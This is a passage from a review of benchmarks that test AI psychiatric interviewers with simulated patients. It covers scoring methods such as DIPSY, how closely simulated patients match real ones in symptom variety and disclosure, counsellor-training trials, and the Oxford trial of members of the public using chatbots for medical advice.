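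PsyCPG gives the patient model the whole profile and instructs it to withhold certain facts, but the model can reveal them anyway. Other designs prevent this by keeping hidden facts from the model until they can be revealed. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the model that writes the replies receives a hidden fact only when the clinician has met a set condition and the patient's trust is high enough. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive.

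*PsyInterviewee* (2026) also lets the conversation change how the patient behaves and how much she discloses, but not the clinical facts. *MedConceal* (2026) simulates patients who gradually reveal hidden concerns, and bases them on real exchanges with clinicians on Reddit. Making disclosure depend on trust tests more of the interviewer's skill at drawing out information than having the patient simply answer each question. But it requires judging whether a question was considerate, and even psychiatrists often disagree about empathy.

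The stopping rule can change the result too. Mohammadi and colleagues allow 16 exchanges. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), the patient ends the conversation once she has raised everything on her agenda, the doctor has explained the next steps and she has no questions left. Schmidgall and colleagues set no limit for the psychiatrists' consultations. The AI interviewer they trained in simulation took a median of 60 turns, and the untrained version took eight. The trained version scored higher, and its largest gains were in taking a history, which is easier in a longer interview. A 16-turn limit would have ended its typical interview about a quarter of the way through.

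The scoring key usually contains a diagnosis, which can come from the manual used to write the simulated patient, a hospital record, or experts who reread the case.

### One turn of DIPSY, step by step

DIPSY, in which GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached similar accuracy in interviews of very different lengths, controls especially tightly what its simulated patients disclose. Shin and colleagues take the patient profiles from MentalKG, a database that links psychiatric disorders to their symptoms and other DSM-5 requirements. They use five profiles for each of 23 disorders and give each profile to three invented people with different lives, for a total of 345 patients. Before the interview, a language model writes a sentence for every symptom in the patient's own words, without clinical terms. The patient answers "What brings you in today?" with one of these sentences.

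After that, each turn works as follows:

1. The interviewer asks a question. The simulator finds the one item in the hidden profile that the question is about, or returns "none".
2. A second call to the model writes the patient's reply. It receives that item and none of the other hidden symptoms. If nothing matched, the patient says that she isn't sure or hasn't noticed anything like that.
3. A judge model records which symptoms the reply confirmed or denied. The program then updates the reference list, which contains the disorders still compatible with what the patient has said.
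4. The interviewer writes its own list of possible disorders, and the program compares the two lists.

The program rules out a disorder if the patient denies a symptom that it requires, then sorts the remaining disorders into three tiers. The top tier contains disorders for which the patient has confirmed enough symptoms in every required group. The middle tier contains those for which she has confirmed at least one required symptom, and the lowest contains those for which she has confirmed only optional symptoms. The reference list includes every disorder in the highest tier that isn't empty, and always includes the patient's true disorder.

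Suppose our patient has so far described little more than low mood. The reference list is depression, bipolar II disorder and dysthymia. The interviewer's list is depression and generalised anxiety disorder. The Jaccard score divides the number of disorders on both lists by the number on either:

Jaccard = 1 / 4 = 0.25

The interviewer's list and the reference list name four disorders between them, and only depression is on both. The interviewer loses marks for including anxiety, which the evidence does not support, and for leaving out bipolar II and dysthymia, which the evidence does support. Shin and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of the interviewer's list that is also on the reference list (1/2), and recall is the share of the reference list that the interviewer included (1/3).

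The question targeting score applies to the interviewer's next question. A symptom counts as relevant if it belongs to some but not all of the disorders on the interviewer's own list, or if one of those disorders requires it. The score is the share of symptoms in the question that are relevant, multiplied by the share that the patient has not yet confirmed or denied. With depression and generalised anxiety on the list, a new question about muscle tension should score 1, because tension is a symptom of anxiety but not of depression. A question about sleep should score 0, because both disorders can disturb it.

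A question about periods of high energy should also score 0 under this formula, because high energy is a symptom of neither disorder. Yet this patient's diagnosis depends on the answer. If the interviewer had put bipolar II on its list, the question would score 1.

Shin and colleagues chose this design to judge questions separately from hypotheses. The Jaccard score is meant to detect the missing disorder, while the question score measures whether the interviewer's questions follow from its own list. The drawback is that an interviewer can lose marks for routinely asking about mania, as a careful psychiatrist would.

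Evidence sufficiency measures how fully the interviewer has established the requirements of the disorder it chooses, whether or not the choice is correct. Required symptoms count double. For example, a disorder might have two required symptoms, four optional ones, a minimum duration and an effect on daily life. If the patient has confirmed both required symptoms and two optional ones, the symptom part is (4 + 2) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If the interviewer has also established the duration but never asked about daily life, the score is the average of the three parts, (0.75 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.58.

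Final accuracy is the share of interviews that end with the disorder from which the profile was written.

### What DIPSY found

Five models interviewed the patients, with a limit of 20 turns. These are the results when GPT 5.6 Terra played the patients and acted as judge:

| Interviewer | Final accuracy | Average turns | Jaccard | Question targeting | Evidence sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
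| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 8.4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 | 74% | 15.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% | 7.3 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 11.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 19.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

With 345 patients, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the top three are hard to separate on accuracy, but they behaved very differently. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly diagnosed one patient with generalised anxiety in seven turns, and every question it asked earned full marks. GPT 5.4 also diagnosed another anxious patient correctly, but it kept asking questions until it had used all 20, even though its list had matched the reference list from the fifth turn onwards.

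Every DIPSY patient has exactly one disorder, so extra questions can never uncover a second one. GPT 5.4's extra questions may therefore seem less useful in this test than they would be in a clinic, where a few more might reveal that an anxious patient also drinks heavily.

Interview length also depends on the simulator. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played the patients and acted as judge, GPT 5.4 needed only 10.6 turns on average. This may be partly because Gemini's patients gave longer replies, at 60 words compared with 40. The five interviewers ranked in the same order on Jaccard, question targeting and length in both versions, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual figures.

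Most of the models had higher precision than recall, meaning that they tended to drop plausible disorders too early. For example, in an interview with a patient who had bipolar II disorder, Qwen3 235B had narrowed its list to major depression by the seventh turn. Two turns later, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people with ideas, unprompted. The reference list no longer included major depression, but Qwen3 235B kept asking about depressive symptoms and diagnosed major depression with an evidence sufficiency of 1.00.

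Qwen3 235B wrongly diagnosed depression, although it had established everything that diagnosis requires. The clue did come up in this interview, so the model's mistake was in interpreting it. Such cases were common among the weaker models. Wrong diagnoses with an evidence score of at least 0.5 made up 19% of Qwen3 235B's interviews and 30% of Llama's. A clinician who received only the final report of such an interview would see a well-supported diagnosis.

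### How well the scores match psychiatrists' ratings

Two psychiatrists rated 397 of the interviewers' lists and 351 of their questions. The Jaccard score correlated at 0.43 with their average rating of the lists, and question targeting correlated at 0.46 with their average rating of the questions. Each score was almost unrelated to the other set of ratings, so the two scores seem to measure different things.

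Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which is 18% for lists and 21% for questions. Disagreement between the psychiatrists explains only a small part of the rest. Given how much they agreed with each other (0.63 for lists and 0.77 for questions), even a perfect measure would correlate with their average rating at only about 0.88 and 0.93. Adjusting for this limit raises both correlations to about 0.49, which still leaves roughly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

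This is a modest result, especially since the psychiatrists rated the material on criteria written to match the two scores. Some of the gap may come from the rule that keeps the true disorder on the reference list. If a patient with bipolar II has so far mentioned only poor sleep, an interviewer loses marks for not listing bipolar II, though a psychiatrist would hardly object, since nothing yet points to it. The question score also gives all relevant questions equal credit, while a psychiatrist may think one of them far more urgent. Nobody has tested either explanation. For now, the scores seem good enough to compare models over hundreds of interviews, but too imprecise to judge whether a particular question was good.

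### Asking for more, or holding back

A DIPSY patient always has enough symptoms for a diagnosis, so an interviewer never has to conclude that it can't make one. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a test in which that is sometimes the right conclusion. It uses 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English and divided into up to five sections. The model reads the presenting symptoms first, then the history, the examinations and any other relevant diagnoses. At each stage it can diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose.

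Two psychiatrists decided whether each note contained enough for a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. Presacan and colleagues did not use the hospital's diagnoses as the answer key, because the hospital's clinicians had met the patients and may have known things the notes leave out.

Even with the full note and explicit permission to decline, most of the nine models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists thought had too little information for a diagnosis. Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral 3.1 24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

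When the models received the notes one section at a time, with no instruction about asking for more, GPT-5.4 requested further information at the first stage in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in more than half. Telling the models to wait for sufficient evidence greatly reduced premature diagnoses but left many cases undiagnosed. The instruction seems to have made the models more reluctant to diagnose in general, without making them much better at recognising which cases were incomplete.

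The answer key is least reliable for insufficient notes, which matter most here. The two psychiatrists agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and 9% were insufficient. They disagreed about the other 10%, which a senior psychiatrist then settled. Kappa was 0.59 and Gwet's AC was 0.87, and they differ this much because so few notes were insufficient.

Safe-Psych also doesn't test what the model asks, because any request for information, however vague, reveals the same next section. It therefore measures whether a model recognises that it needs more information, while DIPSY measures whether the model can get that information. DIPSY patients with too few symptoms for any diagnosis would test both skills together.

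### Does a better interview lead to a better diagnosis?

Mohammadi and colleagues tested interviewing and diagnosis separately by swapping parts of their own system. One AI agent interviews the patient, and another reads the transcript and makes the diagnosis. The researchers compared each agent with a plainly prompted version of the same model. The full interviewer could keep notes, consult expert-written advice and look up disorders in ICD-11. Both diagnosers read the same transcripts from 53 simulated patients. The table shows how often the first diagnosis matched the answer key.

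| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna (cheaper) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interviewer, plain diagnoser | 74% | 62% |
| Plain interviewer, full diagnoser | 75% | 72% |
| Full interviewer, plain diagnoser | 83% | 64% |
| Both full versions | 83% | 77% |

Terra gained almost entirely from better interviews. Luna gained more from a better diagnoser, so it had apparently failed to use information already in the transcript. The sample was small, with ten percentage points equal to about five patients, and the team had used the same patients while developing the system. On 81 new patients, the full system was right for 60% and the plain one for 52%.

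Two psychologists also rated a sample of Terra's interviews without knowing which version had conducted them. They preferred the full interviewer's rapport and conversational flow, but rated its diagnostic questioning about the same. Their ratings therefore did not provide evidence that its interviews were more informative.

LingxiDiagBench reports a similar result on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues modeled 16,000 synthetic patients on records from a Shanghai hospital. They tested 13 language models with four interviewing strategies, ranging from free conversation to a five-phase clinical guideline supplemented with diagnostic criteria. GPT-4o scored the interviews on qualities such as completeness, depth and communication. These scores correlated with diagnostic performance at 0.43.

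A correlation of that size allows large exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking, following the guideline without the added criteria, had one of the better interview scores (3.81 out of 6) but one of the worst overall diagnostic scores (29.5 out of 100). Grok 4.1 Fast, working through a tree of symptoms, scored lower for its interviews (2.98) but higher for its diagnoses (37.9).

Models often did worse when they had to collect the information themselves. GPT-5 Mini assigned 41% of patients to the correct one of 12 categories when it read finished consultations, but at most 25% when it conducted the interviews. Xu and colleagues attribute these drops in accuracy to ineffective questioning. They are probably mostly right, although the finished consultations also came from a different interviewer.

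Neither of these tests compared the models with human interviewers. In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 14 medical trainees and eight experts (five psychiatrists and three psychologists) to work in the same simulated hospital as 12 language models. The simulated patients were based on 1,193 real records covering 76 disorders. Each participant interviewed the patient, ordered examinations, wrote a clinical note, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. Most of the objective scores measured how much of the original record the participant had recovered.

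Yang and colleagues report that the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, trailed the trainees by 27 percentage points and the experts by 37, averaged over five objective scores. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gaps on the same average, at about 26 and 36 points.

Interviewing was not the main source of these gaps. GPT-5.5 uncovered 69% of the facts patients could supply, compared with 78% for trainees and 82% for experts. The largest difference was in ordering examinations, where GPT-5.5 ordered 23% of those in the record and the experts ordered 92%. Part of that difference may reflect medical judgment, but part may reflect familiarity with what hospitals routinely order, which a model could probably learn from a list.

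In its interviews, GPT-5.5 recovered 85% of the facts about the patient's main complaint, but only 56% of those about mental state, which includes mood, thinking and perception. Psychiatrists rely heavily on mental state facts, and patients are less likely to volunteer them.

An interviewer's empathy score was a poor guide to how many facts it uncovered. Specialised judge models gave the human experts 1.22 out of 5 for expressed empathy. MedGemma 4B scored highest, at 2.16, but uncovered 26% of the facts in its interviews. In one case, a patient said she was anxious and sometimes heard strange sounds. Qwen3 14B told her how frightening that must be and asked her to say more. GPT-5.5 asked whether the sounds were like whispering in her ear or came from outside. GPT-5.5 recovered 90% of the relevant facts over the whole interview and scored 1 for empathy, while Qwen3 14B recovered 7.5% and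 scored 4.

Being blunt did not hurt GPT-5.5, because the patient kept answering. In a simulation with a trust rule, GPT-5.5 might have gotten much less information, so the advantage of asking directly depends partly on the patient's disclosure policy.

### Does the key only reward following the manual?

Shin and colleagues use DSM criteria to write their simulated patients, to decide which disorders fit the patients' answers, and to score the evidence. An interviewer that has memorized the DSM is therefore tested only on patients who match it. Each patient meets the full criteria for only one disorder, and the simulator treats every symptom outside the profile as absent. Real patients often have several disorders, or fall one symptom short of a diagnosis.

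This objection weakens high scores more than low ones. A model that can't recognise bipolar II disorder in a textbook case is unlikely to recognise it in a messier one, so Llama's score of 41% is a reason for concern. Claude Sonnet 5's 76% is much weaker evidence about how it would do in a clinic. A conventionalist about diagnosis would add that a correct diagnosis mostly means applying the manual correctly, and that a test of this skill needs no further justification.

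Taking the answer key from hospital records avoids the circularity and brings in patients who fit the manual less neatly, such as the 308 in MentalHospital who have more than one disorder. But a record contains only what the hospital's clinicians found out. Suppose none of them asked our patient about periods of high energy. Her record lists only depression, and the simulated patient built from it can't disclose the week when she slept little. An AI interviewer that asks about high energy will be told "no", and one that never asks will still get full marks for diagnosing depression. A benchmark built from the Norwegian hospitals' records would probably have included many such omissions in its answer key.

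I think the manual-based key is better for testing elicitation, because the evaluator at least knows that the fact is there to find. Record-based cases are better for testing how a system handles a realistic mix of patients. An evaluator could also run the same interviewers on both kinds of patient. If their ranking changed, some of them had probably learned the manual, or the hospitals' habits, better than they had learned to interview.

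Because DIPSY releases one item at a time, evaluators could also score the interviewer by the share of hidden facts it uncovers, a measure that would depend less on the manual.

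## Do simulated patients answer like real ones?

An expert who reads one interview with a simulated patient can judge whether a real person might talk like that, but not whether a hundred simulated patients would differ from one another as much as a hundred real ones do.

This example uses four invented answer sheets for the PHQ-9. For each item, the person rates how often a problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day).

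| Item | Anna (real) | Ben (real) | Simulated patient 1 | Simulated patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Energy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Appetite | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Concentration | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Slowed down or restless | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

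Each of the four sheets adds up to 16, and any one of them could belong to a real patient. But Anna sleeps badly and has no energy, while Ben sleeps well and feels like a failure. Their answers differ by a total of 14 points across the items. The simulated patients' answers differ by only 2, because both have every symptom at about the same middling level.

*The Average Patient* (2026) reports that simulated psychiatric patients really are about this alike, and explains why they might be.

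### Two bits of information

Many simulated patients start from a persona, a short text telling the model whom to play. It may say little more than that the person has moderately severe depression. If the persona names one of four severities, two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which, so it carries at most two bits of information. Any other difference between patients has to come from randomness in the model's answers:

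variety in the answers ≤ information in the persona + randomness in each answer

The 17 models in the study averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits of randomness per answer, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. An answer chosen at random from four equally likely options would have two bits. Over nine items, the models' averages allow at most the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets for each severity, out of 262,144 possible sheets. The averages for real people allow about 1,300 to 12,500.

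This limits how much the patients can differ, but doesn't predict what they will say. The paper's hypothesis is that a model given only a severity scores each item at the level typical of that severity. On the PHQ-9, it would score every item 1 for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe, giving totals of 9, 18 and 27. A total of 18 is well above the questionnaire's range for moderate depression, 10 to 14. The models' actual median totals were 12, 17 and 25.

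Real symptoms tend to occur in groups, so making the answers more random would not solve the problem. The simulated patients showed some of this grouping, but less than real samples did. When the researchers added enough random noise to make the simulated patients as varied as real ones, the resemblance to real symptom grouping almost vanished.

### Comparing people with the same total

The researchers compared each simulated patient only with real people who had the same total score. Severely depressed people have more symptoms than mildly depressed ones, so a comparison with the public would mostly measure severity. The real people came from eight samples, including one of 41,714 adults from a US health survey. Each model filled in each questionnaire 50 times at each of four severities, and another 50 times with a warning that the form could detect exaggeration.

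Simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score, depending on the model and questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, for total scores from 15 to 24, simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms in 99% to 100% of responses, compared with 47% to 62% for real people.

Most of the human samples came from the general public. The only clinical sample was of older adults entering a depression trial in rural China, and they reported all nine PHQ-9 symptoms even less often than Americans with the same total scores (2.5% against 5.0%). This suggests that psychiatric patients' answers are no more alike than the general public's.

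The models also didn't say yes to everything. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, they reported fainting in 21% of responses, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. Most people don't picture fainting when they think of a patient with physical complaints, so this fits the idea that the models were imitating a typical patient.

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient would do the same. Clinical psychologists study this by asking healthy people to feign an illness, and the researchers had data from one such study. It included 69 university students with a real injury, many of them psychological, and 39 uninjured students told to fake one for a tuition discount. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, the students who were faking answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores (95% interval 0.75 to 1.03). Models playing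 an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often.

The students had an advantage because each could draw on their own life. The study was small and concerned injuries rather than depression, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.37 is large.

### When every symptom is present

To see how this affects the testing of AI interviewers, the researchers asked simulated patients one fixed question for each PHQ-9 item. A language model then rated the symptoms from the transcript. The researchers gave some patients only a severity level. They gave others the nine answers of a real survey respondent as private background, which the model playing the patient had to put into words.

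The patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, so an interviewer that ignored them and reported every symptom as present would be correct on about 81%. The actual interviewer was correct on 96% to 98%. But patients who knew only their severity lacked at most 0.3% of the symptoms, according to the ratings, so both interviewers would be correct almost every time.

A test that uses such patients gives no credit for noticing that a patient sleeps well. This is a serious gap because clinicians rule out disorders by finding that symptoms are absent.

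The same patients also made the interviewer look bad at judging severity. It placed 42% to 61% of the patients with real profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those who had been told a severity. Most of this drop came from how the patients answered. A patient told to be mildly depressed described something worse, and the interviewer was marked wrong for rating that description accordingly. Among patients told that their depression was mild, moderate or moderately severe, 99% to 100% got a rating above their band.

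The label may be part of the problem, since "moderate depression" can mean a diagnosis as well as a range of scores. The researchers tested this on the questionnaire by dropping the label and describing only how the person's daily life had suffered. Even when they described mild effects, 94% to 98% of responses from the two models they tried scored above the mild range.

### Giving the patient someone's real symptoms

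The obvious way to make simulated patients' answers more varied is to give the patients more detailed personas. The table shows how varied their PHQ-9 answers became, as a percentage of the variety among real people with the same total scores. Each figure is the median for seven models.

| What the model received | Variety |
|---|---|
| Severity only | 16% |
| Severity and a biography | 23% |
| Severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
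| Detailed personas written with psychologists | 41% |
| A target total and five real people's answer sheets | 48% |

Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either, and none of 52 configurations got past 57%. A model can also fail to use the information in a long persona. In one test, the models answered the PHQ-9 as 400 counselling clients, each with an intake form. Only 43% to 68% of their answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people with the same total scores.

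Simulated patients varied more when each was given a real person's symptoms. Two interviews differed by 3.3 to 4.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 when patients were given only their severity. This restored half to two-thirds of the variety in the original profiles. Profiles drawn from a statistical model of the survey worked about as well, which is useful where privacy rules prevent using real answers.

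Some of the missing variety was lost when the simulated patients put their symptoms into words. They tended to make mild symptoms sound worse, and the model that rated the transcripts exaggerated them further. When the profile gave a symptom as "several days", the model rated it too high 91% of the time. Five graduate students who rated 64 of the transcripts rated these symptoms too high 75% of the time.

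The students had no clinical training, and models did all the other rating. The students found the same difference in severity accuracy, placing 35% of the severity-only patients and 56% of the real-profile patients in the right band. The fixed script is a bigger limitation, because an interviewer that followed up on vague replies might have recovered more of the differences between patients or led the model to invent more symptoms.

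Many of the simulators used to test AI interviewers already specify symptoms, so the two-bit limit does not apply to them. Mohammadi and colleagues build patients from health records, and the facts each patient must preserve include "relevant negatives," which are symptoms the person is known not to have. DIPSY patients deny every symptom outside their profile. One of the three psychologists who checked them considered those denials errors and rated the patients' fidelity to their profiles at 3.93 out of 5, while the others gave 4.87 and 4.75. The objection is reasonable, because a patient whose profile doesn't mention appetite may still eat poorly. But without the denials, Shin and colleagues would have had no absent symptoms to test. DIPSY's five symptom profiles for each disorder also capture only a little of the variation among people with the same diagnosis.

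### Believable cases, wrong population

A related problem appears when researchers ask models to simulate a population instead of patients of a stated severity. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four inexpensive models fill in the PHQ-8, which omits the question about death and self-harm. Each model answered for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and was told to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group. The models gave 28,800 responses in total.

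Individual responses look sensible. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the high-scoring responses reported at least one of these on more than half the days. Shuffling the answers at random within each group would have produced about four times as many high-scoring responses that reported neither that often.

As a population, simulated patients score much too high. Their average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points above the survey averages in every group that Keough could compare. The table covers only the cisgender personas because the survey has no usable figures for transgender people.

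| PHQ-8 score | Simulated | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 55% | 15% |
| 10 or more (the usual screening threshold) | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| 20 or more (severe) | none of 14,400 | 0.6% |

Some of the excess may come from the comparison. The survey used interviewers, and people admit to more symptoms on a written form. Depression has also become more common since most of the survey data were collected. Against the most recent survey, which let people answer in private, the excess shrank by about a point in each group but did not disappear.

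The simulated patients also got differences between groups wrong. Black adults in the survey scored 0.33 points higher than white adults on average, but the simulated difference was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Keough warns that anyone who used these patients to check a tool for racial bias could wrongly conclude that it was unbiased.

Keough found that when a model answered the same prompt twice, the two responses fell into different severity categories about a third of the time, but their totals differed by less than two points on average. Many totals were close to the threshold of 10, where a small difference can change the category without making the patients much more diverse. The result therefore need not contradict *The Average Patient*, even though it seems to show too much variety rather than too little.

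### How simulated patients talk

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most common problems with simulated patients. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) measured both in *PSI-Bench*. They ran seven language models in two simulators for training counsellors and compared the output with human conversations about depression.

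Human patients wrote 18 words per message on average, while simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319, depending on the model and simulator. Throughout the conversation, 30% to 50% of human messages were emotionally neutral, but simulated patients hardly ever wrote a neutral message after their first.

Simulated patients also recovered too fast. Throughout the first 16 turns, human patients were still stuck on the problem in more than 40% of their messages, with little reflection. Simulated patients had mostly moved on by about the third turn, and their messages were turning positive by the fourth.

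An AI counsellor tested on such patients could get credit for an improvement that would have happened whatever it said. An evaluator could check for this by testing a deliberately poor counsellor on the same patients. If the patients cheer up just as quickly, their improvement is not evidence of good counselling.

The human conversations in PSI-Bench were acted or crowd-sourced, so they may differ from real therapy. A language model also played the counsellor in the simulated conversations, and may have rushed the patients. Hoang and colleagues got consistent results with a second counsellor model, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

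Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations, and their majority choice matched the PSI-Bench ranking 92% of the time. Every pair came from simulators at least four places apart in that ranking, so the agreement is reassuring only about large differences. The choice of simulator mattered more than model size. In both simulators, a 20-billion-parameter model came closer to the human conversations than the 120-billion-parameter model from the same family.

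The clinicians who validated VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, gave its simulated users a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems, but 3 for how they communicated. The clinicians also complained that the simulated users repeated themselves.

More worryingly for a safety test, the simulated users often did not behave as instructed. Bentley and colleagues had assigned each user a level of suicide risk and a level of disclosure. Clinicians who read the conversations recognised the intended risk level in 72% of ratings, and in most of the mismatches the risk seemed lower than intended. They recognised the intended disclosure level in only 36.5% of ratings, about the rate expected from guessing among three levels.

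A developer therefore can't show that a chatbot copes with guarded users just by instructing the simulated users to be guarded. It would be safer to have clinicians rate how much the simulated users disclosed in the finished conversations, then report the results for those who actually held back.

### Patients who hide or exaggerate

Without special instructions, simulated patients often fail to resist convincingly, according to *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026). Like some of the simulators described earlier, *PatientAct* (2026) ties disclosure to trust. It also makes the patient visibly uncomfortable if the counsellor raises certain topics too early.

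*Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates dishonesty more directly. Its patients may conceal or exaggerate symptoms on some topics and be frank about others. Empathy from the interviewer raises a patient's trust score, and pressure raises the stress score. Stressed patients become evasive and contradict themselves. The interviewer keeps a running suspicion score, and once that score passes a threshold, it stops working through its list and asks probing questions to cross-check the patient's story.

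An interviewer with this reasoning step judged the patient's severity correctly in 76.2% of cases, compared with 50.3% for one that only went through the questions. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's separate results for mild, moderate and severe cases imply an overall accuracy of about 67%.

People with backgrounds in psychology or psychiatry also read excerpts and rated how dishonest the patient seemed. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the system's suspicion score, at 0.29. The score was much better at the cruder task of separating excerpts the raters doubted from those they considered reliable. In a pair with one of each, the doubted excerpt would have the higher score 94.5% of the time.

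The answer key in this test is the patient's hidden profile, and the lies follow patterns that the researchers took from the psychiatric literature. The results show that an interviewer can detect those patterns when a language model acts them out. Real deception may be harder to catch. In *The Average Patient*, 15 of the 17 models raised both their total and their share of "extremely" answers when they switched from playing an injured student to a faker. The human fakers' totals were no higher than the injured students'. An interviewer that learned to detect exaggeration from simulated patients might therefore look for a sign that human fakers don't give.

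### What simulated patients are still good for

Simulated patients are most useful for tests that would be unethical to run on real people, such as trying out an unproven chatbot on someone in a suicidal crisis. A simulated user can present the same crisis to three chatbots, and again after each update. *ResidencyRL* (2026), a system for training medical AI in simulation, gives some of its patients a fixed set of instructions for difficult behaviour, so that every version of the model faces the same challenge.

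This use doesn't require a realistic population. If a chatbot ignores a message that a suicidal person could plausibly send, the developer should fix the chatbot, however rare such messages are. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because real users may hint at their plans in ways that the simulated ones never do. Evaluators also need to check that the crisis appears in the transcript. In the interviews for *The Average Patient*, the cloud platform's content filter removed 79% of Llama 3.3's answers about suicidal thoughts when the model played patients of a stated severity. The filter even blocked denials that repeated the wording of the question.

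Comparing two interviewers on the same patients can also work, as long as flaws in the simulation don't favour one of them. Patients who have every symptom would favour an interviewer that assumes the worst, and talkative ones would favour an interviewer that never follows up. Absolute figures, such as an interviewer's accuracy or the share of patients who screen positive, are the least trustworthy.

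Training depends less on how closely simulated patients match real ones, because a practice partner can be useful without being typical. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested simulated practice with 94 novice counsellors. Each had a ten-minute text conversation with one simulated patient, practised for twenty minutes with a second, and then had another ten-minute conversation with a third. During the practice session, a randomly chosen half also received AI feedback on their replies, with suggested alternatives.

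In the group that received feedback, the share of replies containing a good question rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the share that reflected the patient's words back well rose by 3.7 points. In the group without feedback, neither share rose significantly and the share showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 points, although the group became more confident in its listening skills.

Louie and colleagues think the simulated patients were partly responsible. The patients were told to resist suggestions, and both groups made fewer clumsy suggestions by the end. But the patients responded the same way to empathetic and cold replies, so novices without feedback had no reason to keep trying to show empathy. The third patient was also less forthcoming about feelings, which may have led novices to ask more questions and show less empathy.

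Participants had rated these patients 6.1 to 6.3 out of 7 for authenticity, so the flaw was not obvious even after 40 minutes of conversation. One participant noticed that the patients kept politely refusing advice, when a real person would sooner pretend to accept it and end the discussion.

The experiment suggests that practice with feedback works better than practice alone. It had no group that trained without AI, and automated classifiers scored the replies. The final conversation was also with a simulated patient, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement would carry over to real clients.

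*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a later, longer trial of the same training system, in which students on a course practise with 30 simulated patients. One patient, a 24-year-old called Katrina, has thoughts of suicide but plays them down. Her instructions are to open up gradually if the student shows empathy.

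## What changes when real people take the patient's place?

A simulated patient works from a profile that lists the important facts of her case. A real person with a bad headache may not know that a doctor would want to hear how quickly it came on, and may type only that her head hurts and ask what to do.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and where to seek care. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and paid them £2.25 each.

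Participants acted out written scenarios as though they were happening to them at home. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema with friends. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what was relevant. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

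Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on their combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most chose a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

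| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the models did so about a third of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher than theirs. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

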